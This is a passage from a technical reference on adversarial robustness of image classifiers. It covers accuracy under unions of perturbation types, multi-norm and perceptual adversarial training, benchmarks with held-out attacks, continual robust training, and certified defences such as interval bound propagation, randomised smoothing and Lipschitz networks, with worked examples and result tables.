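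They got the same result from a network with no adversarial training that rounded every pixel to black or white before labelling the digit. On upright digits, rounding kept the error under the ℓ∞ attack to at most 11.4%, about as low as PGD training did. A change of 0.3 can push a pixel across the midpoint only if its brightness is between 0.2 and 0.8, and only about 6% of the pixels in an average digit are in that range. So the robustness seen on MNIST depends heavily on the images being nearly black and white, and a slightly wider threat model removes much of it.

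A defender could add rotated digits and flipped pixels to the training images. Tramèr and colleagues left open "whether we can enumerate all types" of harmful perturbation. If nobody can, the defender has to rely on robustness carrying over from the types used in training to the others.

### Accuracy against a union of attacks

An attacker who can change an image in several ways will use whichever one works on that image. Union accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every type of attack on a stated list.

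Suppose a network keeps 80% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 75% under rotations. Out of 100 images, it misclassifies 20 under the ℓ∞ attacks and 25 under rotations. If the 20 are all among the 25, the network withstands both attacks on 75 images, so union accuracy is 75%. If the two groups do not overlap, it misclassifies 45 images under at least one attack, and union accuracy is 55%. A tester who has only the separate accuracies can't tell where union accuracy falls in this range, so the results have to be recorded image by image.

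The average of the two figures, 77.5%, is higher than any union accuracy the network could have. Yet *Generalist++* (2025) reports the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy as "Union". Radii also vary, and *S2O* (2026) reports union accuracy in two settings, with ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255.

### Training on several types at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways of training against several perturbation types. Both run one attack per type on every training image. "Max" then trains on the attacked version with the highest loss, while "avg" trains on all of them. Compute grows in proportion to the number of types. With ten-step attacks, three types take about 31 passes per batch, compared with 11 for one type.

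The CIFAR-10 tests used ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, ℓ1 changes totalling up to 7.84, and rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to three pixels. The last row of the table shows the accuracy a single network could reach if training on two types had no drawback. This is the lower of the accuracies of two networks, each trained and tested on one of the types.

| Training | Union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Union of ℓ∞ and rotations |
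|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Training on both types of attack beat training on either one, but fell about five points short of the best possible figure. Robustness can also carry over in one direction only. The network trained on ℓ1 attacks kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which were left out of its training, while the ℓ∞-trained network had little protection against ℓ1 attacks.

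Results on MNIST were much worse. Tramèr and Boneh could train separate networks to resist ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, but training one network on all three gave only about 50% union accuracy. The first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network ignored any brightness below a threshold, much like the rounding network of 2018. An ℓ∞ attack cannot raise a black pixel past the threshold, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can if it concentrates its perturbation on a few pixels. PGD could not find these perturbations because the gradient at a black pixel is zero, but attacks that don't use gradients did.

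The networks trained on all three norms also reached a low training loss partly by masking their gradients, even though the training attacks took many steps.

Union accuracy covers only attackers who use one type of perturbation per image. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker split the allowance, for example by using half of the permitted rotation and half of the permitted ℓ∞ change. Splitting between rotation and ℓ∞ changes cut the "max" network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Splitting between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. They proved that for a linear classifier, splitting the allowance between two norms is never stronger than using the better of the two alone, but splitting it between a norm and rotation can be.

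Recent work on robustness to several norms has made modest gains. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a system that sends each image to a suitable mix of robust networks. Its union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks is 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 18.23% on CIFAR-100. The better of two earlier methods reached 37.52% and 15.86%. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one norm at random for each batch, which saves compute because each batch needs only one attack.

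Most published models were trained on a single norm. Talluri tested ten RobustBench models on other norms as well. Their average accuracy over the norms was 12.3 points lower than their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Models trained on ℓ∞ were consistently least accurate under ℓ1.

### When robustness to one type rules out the other

Tramèr and Boneh also used an artificial dataset to prove that the trade-off can be unavoidable. Each input has a label y (+1 or −1), one strong feature x₀ and many weak features. For example, x₀ could equal y in 95% of cases, and there could be 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.02 × y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

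A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time. One that predicts the sign of the sum of the weak features is right about 98% of the time, because for an input with label +1 that sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100.

An attacker allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.04 can move every weak feature from an average of 0.02 to −0.02, which moves their sum from 200 to −200 but hardly changes the strong feature, x₀. An attacker with an ℓ1 allowance of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but using the same allowance on the weak features lowers their sum by only 2.

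No other way of combining the features does better. If the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an input with label +1, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input with label −1, the features point the same way, with exactly the same probabilities. A classifier cannot distinguish these two inputs, so any answer that is correct for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. The error, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, no better than guessing.

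They proved nearly the same result for ℓ∞ changes and rotations, which holds because a rotation can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Photographs don't have this structure, and the five-point shortfall on CIFAR-10 is far from a total conflict. But the theorem shows that no training method can remove the trade-off on every kind of data.

### Scores on held-out types

Kang, Sun and colleagues, in an early revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), measured how well robustness carries over to types of perturbation left out of training. They used ImageNet-100 and eight attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG-compressed form, and artificial fog, snow and striped "Gabor" noise. For each attack, an optimizer searched for the most harmful details, such as the position and brightness of the snowflakes.

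Their score compares a network's accuracy under an attack, summed over six attack strengths, with that of networks trained on the same attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if it had trained on that attack. They then averaged the scores over all attack types except ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

An undefended network scored 14.0, and training on ℓ2 attacks raised the score to 50.7. Robustness to ℓ2 perturbations therefore carried over to quite different kinds of perturbation, though it gave only about half the protection of training on each kind directly. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to the training doubled the compute and raised the score to 50.9.

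When networks were trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, increasing the training radius up to 4/255 improved both the ℓ∞ score and the held-out average. From 8/255 upwards, the ℓ∞ score kept rising but the held-out average fell, so a researcher who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have picked a network that did worse on average against the held-out perturbations.

AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits instead of adversarial examples, also raised the score of an ordinary ResNet-50, from 13.2 to 23.2. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.2% to 95.1%, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it.

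In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues moved to the full ImageNet and built 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack is a formula that turns an image and a list of hidden settings into an altered image, and PGD searches for the most harmful settings within a limit. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses eight of the attacks, including wood grain, shifted colour bands and overlaid polygons ("Kaleidoscope"). The attacker has the model's weights, and the defender may not train on any of the eight attacks. The main score, UA2, is the unweighted average of the model's accuracies under the eight attacks.

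| Network | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

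Only the three ResNet-50 rows compare networks of the same design. In those rows, adversarial training gave limited protection against the eight new types of perturbation. The ℓ2-trained network again did better than the ℓ∞-trained one.

DINOv2, a large transformer trained on unlabelled images without any attacks, has the best score. This is a weak argument against adversarial training, because DINOv2 is larger than the adversarially trained networks and was trained on different data. It does show that high ℓ∞ accuracy and high accuracy on other types of perturbation don't always go together. The two kinds of network also fail on different attacks. The adversarially trained ViT-base kept 52.6% accuracy under the JPEG attack and 8.1% under Kaleidoscope, while DINOv2 kept 14.3% and 46.2%.

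*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and fits a logarithmic curve to their robustness, so each additional image helps less. AdvXL, which did better under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, used adversarial training as well as extra data.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of lengthening the list of types, a trainer can define the perturbation set by what people notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to train on all changes too small to see. No formula for human perception exists, so they used LPIPS, a distance computed with a neural network:

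1. Run both images through a network and collect the outputs of every layer.
2. Rescale the outputs so that each position in the image has length 1, and divide by the square root of the layer's size.
3. Join everything into one long list φ(x) for each image.

The distance between x and x′ is ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂, and the perturbation set contains every image within distance ε of the original. The training objective is otherwise the one Mądry and colleagues used. Projecting onto this set is difficult, so the training attack maximizes the loss minus a penalty for any distance beyond ε.

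To test whether LPIPS tracks human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers about 2,800 pairs of images and asked whether the images in each pair were the same. Each image appeared for one second, with a short blank screen between them. The share of "different" answers for each attack correlated with the LPIPS distance computed from AlexNet's layers (r = 0.94).

They then tested ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 against four attacks: ℓ∞ at 8/255, ℓ2 at 1, small shifts in pixel positions, and colour changes. The last column shows accuracy under their own attack, which searches the whole LPIPS set.

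| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ accuracy | Union of the four types | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 85.0% | 39.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four types, "max" | 84.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, LPIPS from the network in training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

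Perceptual training used none of the four perturbation types, yet it matched or beat training on all four and took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, where the test also included JPEG attacks, it reached 32.5% union accuracy, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training.

These types of perturbation were absent from training, but they lie mostly inside the perceptual set. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every image vulnerable to ℓ2 changes or pixel shifts was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The result is therefore better evidence for choosing a broad perturbation set than for robustness outside it. Training on the broad set, with AlexNet supplying the distance, also gave clean accuracy 15 points lower and ℓ∞ accuracy 20 points lower than ℓ∞ training did. Even the best network was only 9.8% accurate against an attacker who searches the whole perceptual set.

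### Average and worst case over 180 attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types were the three norms, colour changes, pixel shifts, elastic warping, two JPEG attacks and the LPIPS attacks. For each of the 180 attacks, they scored a model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack. A model with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the ResNet-18 has 60%.

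Averaged over all the attacks, the best model scored 67.76. In the worst case, the best score was 3.30, so every model had some attack under which it kept almost none of the specialist's accuracy. Dai and colleagues describe this as worse than random guessing. The worst-case score is lower partly because it includes the strongest settings of every attack, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest, and no model averaged more than 38.48 on elastic warping.

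Some advice from ℓ∞ research also failed here. Dai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on LPIPS attacks, and the two smaller ones generally scored higher than the two larger ones. They suspect that large networks overfit to the kinds of perturbation they train on. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score and left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because the networks became less robust to elastic warping.

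### Do researchers' attacks resemble attackers' choices?

Held-out benchmarks contain the attacks that researchers could build and run. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted attacks that were fast, differentiable, exactly bounded and usable on any dataset, so they excluded slower searches and attacks that need a generative model. Attackers have no reason to stay within these limits. Researchers also set the strengths of the attacks by convention. In a companion test on CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues doubled the strength of each attack until a network trained on it fell below 40% accuracy, which doesn't measure how much distortion a real attacker would accept.

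Averages also don't show a model's accuracy on the type of perturbation it handles worst, as was the case in the 2017 competition. The ViT-base averages 25.8% in the ImageNet-UA table, but its accuracy would be at most 8.1% against an attacker who chose Kaleidoscope.

The benchmarks can also understate how robust a network would be in practice. They give the attacker the network's weights, which many real attackers lack. Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight core attacks partly for their effectiveness, so the average leaves out types that barely affect networks. The benchmarks also include perturbations that few attackers will need, such as a wood-grain overlay.

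The largest gap in these tests is visible changes. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that patch attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign, fall outside the perceptual set because they don't have to escape notice. Neither ImageNet-UA's core set nor MultiRobustBench includes a patch attack, so good scores on all of these tests would not be evidence of protection against a printed patch.

Kaufmann and colleagues give online advertising as a real example. Advertisers altered pixels in their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. They chose their changes after seeing the defence, and a test with a fixed list of held-out perturbation types cannot reproduce that.

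### Updating a model as new attacks appear

A defender can update the model each time attackers find a new type of perturbation. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with ℓ2 attacks. They then introduced pixel shifts, ℓ∞ attacks and colour changes in turn, training the same network for ten more epochs after each.

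The training loss also includes a penalty on the Euclidean distance between the network's scores for the clean image and for the attacked one. A theorem in the paper bounds the difference in loss between two attacks by the sum of the largest score changes that each can cause, plus a sampling term. Keeping the scores steady should therefore help against attacks left out of training and slow the loss of robustness to attacks used earlier in training.

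The table follows accuracy under pixel shifts, which the network learned in the first update.

| What each update trains on | After the pixel-shift update | After the ℓ∞ update | After the colour update | Union of all four types at the end | Hours for the three updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.5% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 7.5 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 61.5% | 47.3% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 10.7 |
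| One known attack per batch | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 29.4% | 7.0 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 65.1% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 34.9% | 9.7 |
| Worst of all known attacks | 58.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 36.0% | 18.1 |

Training on the newest attack alone made the network lose almost all the robustness it had learned to pixel shifts. Repeating the earlier attacks prevented most of this loss, and the penalty reduced it further. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) reports similar forgetting in a sequence that begins with FGSM and Square Attack, which are methods of searching for a perturbation rather than new kinds of perturbation.

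Updating on the worst of all known attacks gave slightly better union accuracy than the penalty did. The total training time was about the same, since the penalty nearly doubled the initial training from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. But the penalty made the updates faster. The last one took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, so a newly discovered attack would have less time to do damage.

Training from scratch on all four types with the "max" strategy reached 37.4% union accuracy in 61 hours, while the whole sequence of updates with the penalty reached 34.9% in 27 hours. Training from scratch with one random attack per batch reached 30.8% in 13 hours. This shortcut is not dependable, since Laidlaw and colleagues got 0.7% from it on the same four types, though with a different network and twice the ℓ2 radius. On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch beat updating.

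Much of the gain came before any update. After the initial ℓ2 training, when three of the four types were still unseen, union accuracy over all four was 1.2% without the penalty and 31.3% with it. Penalties helped much less when Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested ℓ2-trained networks on twelve types, including the eight from ImageNet-UA. Average accuracy was 44% without a penalty and 49% with the better penalties, while union accuracy was 0.1% without a penalty and at most 6.2% with one.

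Tests of continual defence have also used short sequences of attacks. *SHIELD* (2025) reports that AIR, the first framework for continual defence, was tested against only two or three attacks in a row. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues used sequences of four, but an ad blocker may face a new attack with every generation of ads.

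## Proofs that hold against every attack on a stated perturbation set

Updating a model protects it against perturbation types already discovered, while a certificate covers every change in a stated set, including changes that no attack has yet found. Computing a certificate requires only the network, the image and the set, whereas the discrepancy theorem of Tramèr and colleagues needs images from the future attack.

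### What a certificate says

The linear classifier from the start of this reference has an exact certificate, because its label cannot flip until ε exceeds |w·x| / ‖w‖₁. If the score is 0.6 and the absolute weights sum to 30, changing each value by up to 0.02 (about 5/255) cannot alter the label, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

Such a proof does not show that the label is correct. For a confidently mislabelled image, it guarantees only that the network makes the same mistake throughout the perturbation set, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. They also distinguish robustness from the ability to prove it. A network may resist every attack even if nobody can show that it does, while a linear classifier always has a certificate, though it covers only tiny perturbations if the classifier's score is close to zero.

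A user can compute the proof for a new photograph because it does not require the correct label. Suppose an attacker altered the photograph by at most ε before it arrived, and the certificate for the received version has radius ε. The original then lies inside the certified set, so the network gives both versions the same label. The user knows that the attacker did not change the network's answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

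### Why exact verification is hard

Many image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If no allowed change can switch any unit on or off, the network acts as one linear map, and the arithmetic above is enough to determine whether an attack can succeed. If a change can switch a unit, a verifier may have to consider both states, and 30 such units have more than a billion combinations.

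Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their solver verified networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, which were about ten times larger than earlier tools could analyse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that exact methods still could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 units, and reached that size only when the networks were trained in ways that limited what they could learn.

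On a small network, exhaustive search can find adversarial examples that an attack misses. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten 8 that a network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from ten random starts at a radius of 0.1. An exhaustive search found a perturbation within that radius that made the network classify it as a 2.

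For larger networks, verifiers compute a range guaranteed to contain every score the attacker can cause. If the worst scores in that range still rank the label first, the image has a certificate. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the range may include scores that no allowed image produces. In that case, modern verifiers split undecided units into their two states.

### Interval bounds on two neurons

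Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = a − b − 0.3

A positive score means "cat". The image is x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, so a is 1.0, b is 0.2 and the score is 0.5. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.1.

1. The inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.7 for x₁ and between 0.3 and 0.5 for x₂.
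2. The lowest a is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the highest is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.
3. The lowest b is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the highest is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. The lowest score is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the highest is 1.2 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.9.

The lowest score is above zero, so no allowed change can turn the cat into anything else.

The IBP range is wider than necessary because the lowest a requires x₁ = 0.5 and the highest b requires x₁ = 0.7, and no single image has both. The score equals 2x₂ − 0.3 throughout this set, so its true range is 0.3 to 0.7. If the network subtracted 0.5 instead of 0.3, the true minimum would be 0.1 but IBP's lower bound would be −0.1, so IBP could not certify the image even though it is robust.

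The excess grows with depth. If two more neurons compute a + b and a − b, their outputs are 2x₁ and 2x₂, which can each vary by ±0.2. IBP widens the ±0.1 at the input to ±0.2 after one layer and ±0.4 after two, twice the true range. Each further pair of such layers doubles this ratio, so after ten layers the IBP range is 32 times as wide as the true one.

### Training on the bounds

Gowal and colleagues used IBP bounds in training. For each image, they set the correct label's score to its lower bound and every other label's score to its upper bound, then compute the usual loss. This loss is an upper bound on the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' objective, whereas the loss at a PGD point is a lower bound. The training loss is a weighted average of the loss from the IBP bounds and the ordinary loss on the clean image. The clean loss has all the weight at first and half at the end, while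 the perturbation radius grows gradually from zero.

Computing the bounds takes about two extra forward passes. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD. Wong and Kolter introduced a tighter method in 2018. It encloses each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative in a convex region, then bounds the resulting linear programme. Even a faster version took two minutes per epoch.

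Certified training can take less compute than adversarial training, but it lowers accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of test images, compared with 21.78% for the best earlier result. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, at a radius of only 1/255, they certified 6.13%, with 15.96% clean accuracy. PGD training of the same network gave 48.48% clean accuracy and 29.97% accuracy under a PGD attack, but no guarantee against other attacks.

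Loose bounds hurt less than the ten-layer arithmetic suggests, because training changes the network in ways that make the bounds tighter. On the CIFAR-10 network, IBP alone certified 31.56% of images, half a percentage point less than the exact solver. Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* follows earlier work in attributing this to a loss that is harder to optimize.

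Newer methods relax the training loss to recover accuracy. SABR, for example, computes interval bounds over a small box around a PGD point instead of over the whole perturbation set. This loss may be lower than the true worst case, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the whole set after training.

AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combines adversarial and certified training. It first trains a teacher adversarially. A student with the same architecture then learns to give the same outputs on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, with an interval bound propagation (IBP) loss added. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack with certified accuracy at the same ℓ∞ radius.

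| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
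| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros are based on ten images per teacher, and the verifier could not prove robustness on any of them within 1,000 seconds. They reflect how hard the teachers are to verify, since AutoAttack also failed to fool the same networks on many images. On MNIST, the student's certified accuracy is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack, so the student is provably more robust than the teacher on this test set.

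The highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the same comparison is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network that limits how fast its scores can change. That is about 35 points below the best AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench. Loose proofs explain little of this gap, at least for AD-CERT, because attacks reduce its student's accuracy to 36.69%, less than one point above its certified accuracy, so training the student to be provably robust made it less robust to actual attacks.

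### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues turn any classifier f into a new one, g, that adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. They derive a guarantee for g from the share of votes for the winning label, without analysing the network.

Suppose there are two labels and f returns "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies. The attacker moves the image by a change δ of Euclidean length r, so the noisy copies now centre on x + δ. The proof finds the classifier f that would lose the most "cat" votes from this move:

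1. Measure how far each noisy copy lies from x in the direction of δ. Before the move, these positions follow a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. The worst f returns "cat" for every copy below some cut-off and the other label for every copy above it, because the copies furthest back become rarest after the move. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, proves that no other f loses more votes.
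3. To give "cat" a share p before the move, the cut-off must be σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
4. After the move, the positions centre on r, so the share of "cat" votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. A move of length 1.0 could cut the "cat" share from 99% to 63% at worst, and a move of length 1.16 to 50%. The same formula holds with more than two labels if the other labels share the remaining 1 − p.

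The proof holds for any f, including networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Ordinary training on noisy images teaches f to recognize them, without any attacks.

### Noisy copies, failures and time

The certifier cannot compute the vote share exactly, so it estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and another 100,000 to compute a conservative lower bound on its share. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive that label, the bound is about 0.989, which reduces the radius in the example from 1.16 to about 1.15.

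The certified radius can be too large by chance. Cohen and colleagues set the probability of this error to at most 0.1% per image, so they would expect at most 0.5 false certificates among 500 images.

Each certificate took 110 seconds for an ImageNet image and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that speed would take about 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them. Predicting a label without a certificate takes fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

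*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification by replacing most of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network near each image. However, Cohen and colleagues' proof requires the network's actual vote shares, so certificates from an approximation are only as reliable as a bound on its error.

### The dimension problem

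The certificate covers changes up to a given Euclidean length, while most adversarial training limits the change to each pixel value. Changing all n values by ε produces a change of length ε√n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388, so a radius of 1.16 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 1.16 / 388 = 0.0030, or about 0.76/255. That is less than a fifth of the customary 4/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius would cover ℓ∞ changes up to 5.3/255.

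*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that this simple conversion gives state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates for smoothing. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on the vote share stays just below 1, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. More noise raises that maximum but lowers accuracy. At σ = 1, the maximum converts to only 2.5/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, and Cohen and colleagues' clean accuracy falls to 44%.

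"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" argues that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can carry four times as much noise and remain equally legible. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold, but so does √n, where n is the number of pixel values. The ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √n, so raising the resolution doesn't change it.

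### Denoising before the vote

Because f can be any function, it can include a step that removes the noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing high-accuracy classifier, without training either, and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The best earlier certified result was 14 points lower, and Cohen and colleagues had reached 49%.

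The denoiser sometimes turns a noisy picture into a clean picture of something else. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to spot these cases and fine-tunes only on the remaining images. It reports higher certified accuracy than earlier denoising methods at every ℓ2 radius tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

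*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) introduces a method that does better than earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion pipelines. Diffusion models still lead on ImageNet in the paper's comparison.

### Networks with a known speed limit

A third family of proofs limits how fast a network's scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the image by a Euclidean distance r never moves its list of scores by more than Lr. The gap between the top two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, which closes it by at most √2·Lr. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

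R = (top score − second score) / (√2·L)

With a gap of 0.5 and L = 1, R is about 0.35. One forward pass gives the scores, so the certificate needs no sampling and has no failure probability. Smoothing works by the same principle. Brau and colleagues show that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed vote share has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, which yields Cohen and colleagues' radius.

A large gap in scores does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network's gap of 10.2 vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24.

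Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the network, but usually one too large to be useful. If each of 32 layers can stretch a change by a factor of two, the product exceeds four billion, even if the network never stretches a real change that much. Designers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any stack of them.

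Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training had limited these networks to modest sizes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates each matrix by a small rotation, approximated well by a few matrix multiplications, and removes the accumulated error once per epoch. It also replaces convolutions with a step that shifts some channels by one position, based on a proof that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves lengths only if it shifts the picture, with or without flipping the sign of every value.

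These changes allowed them to train networks with one to two billion weights. The table compares their ImageNet results with those from smoothing. The third column shows each ℓ2 radius divided by 388, which is the largest ℓ∞ change that radius covers.

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Largest ℓ∞ change covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49% |
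| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 37% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, denoised smoothing | 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 71% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network | 0.14 | 0.09/255 | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network | 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 22.4% |

The Lipschitz results at 0.14 and 1.0 come from two separately trained networks, with clean accuracies of 57.0% and 41.0%. The best previous Lipschitz network had certified 14.2% at 1.0. At 0.14, the new network beat the best earlier one by only half a point, but it did so without the extra generated images the earlier one had trained on. A smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 certifies more images at a radius of 1.0 than a Lipschitz network with two billion weights, but the ResNet's guarantee is probabilistic and takes 100,000 passes instead of one.

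Accuracy under attack is much higher than certified accuracy at the same radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 2, Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet model kept 70.4% accuracy under attack, while Cohen and colleagues certified 19%. To cover the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.1, three times the largest in the table.

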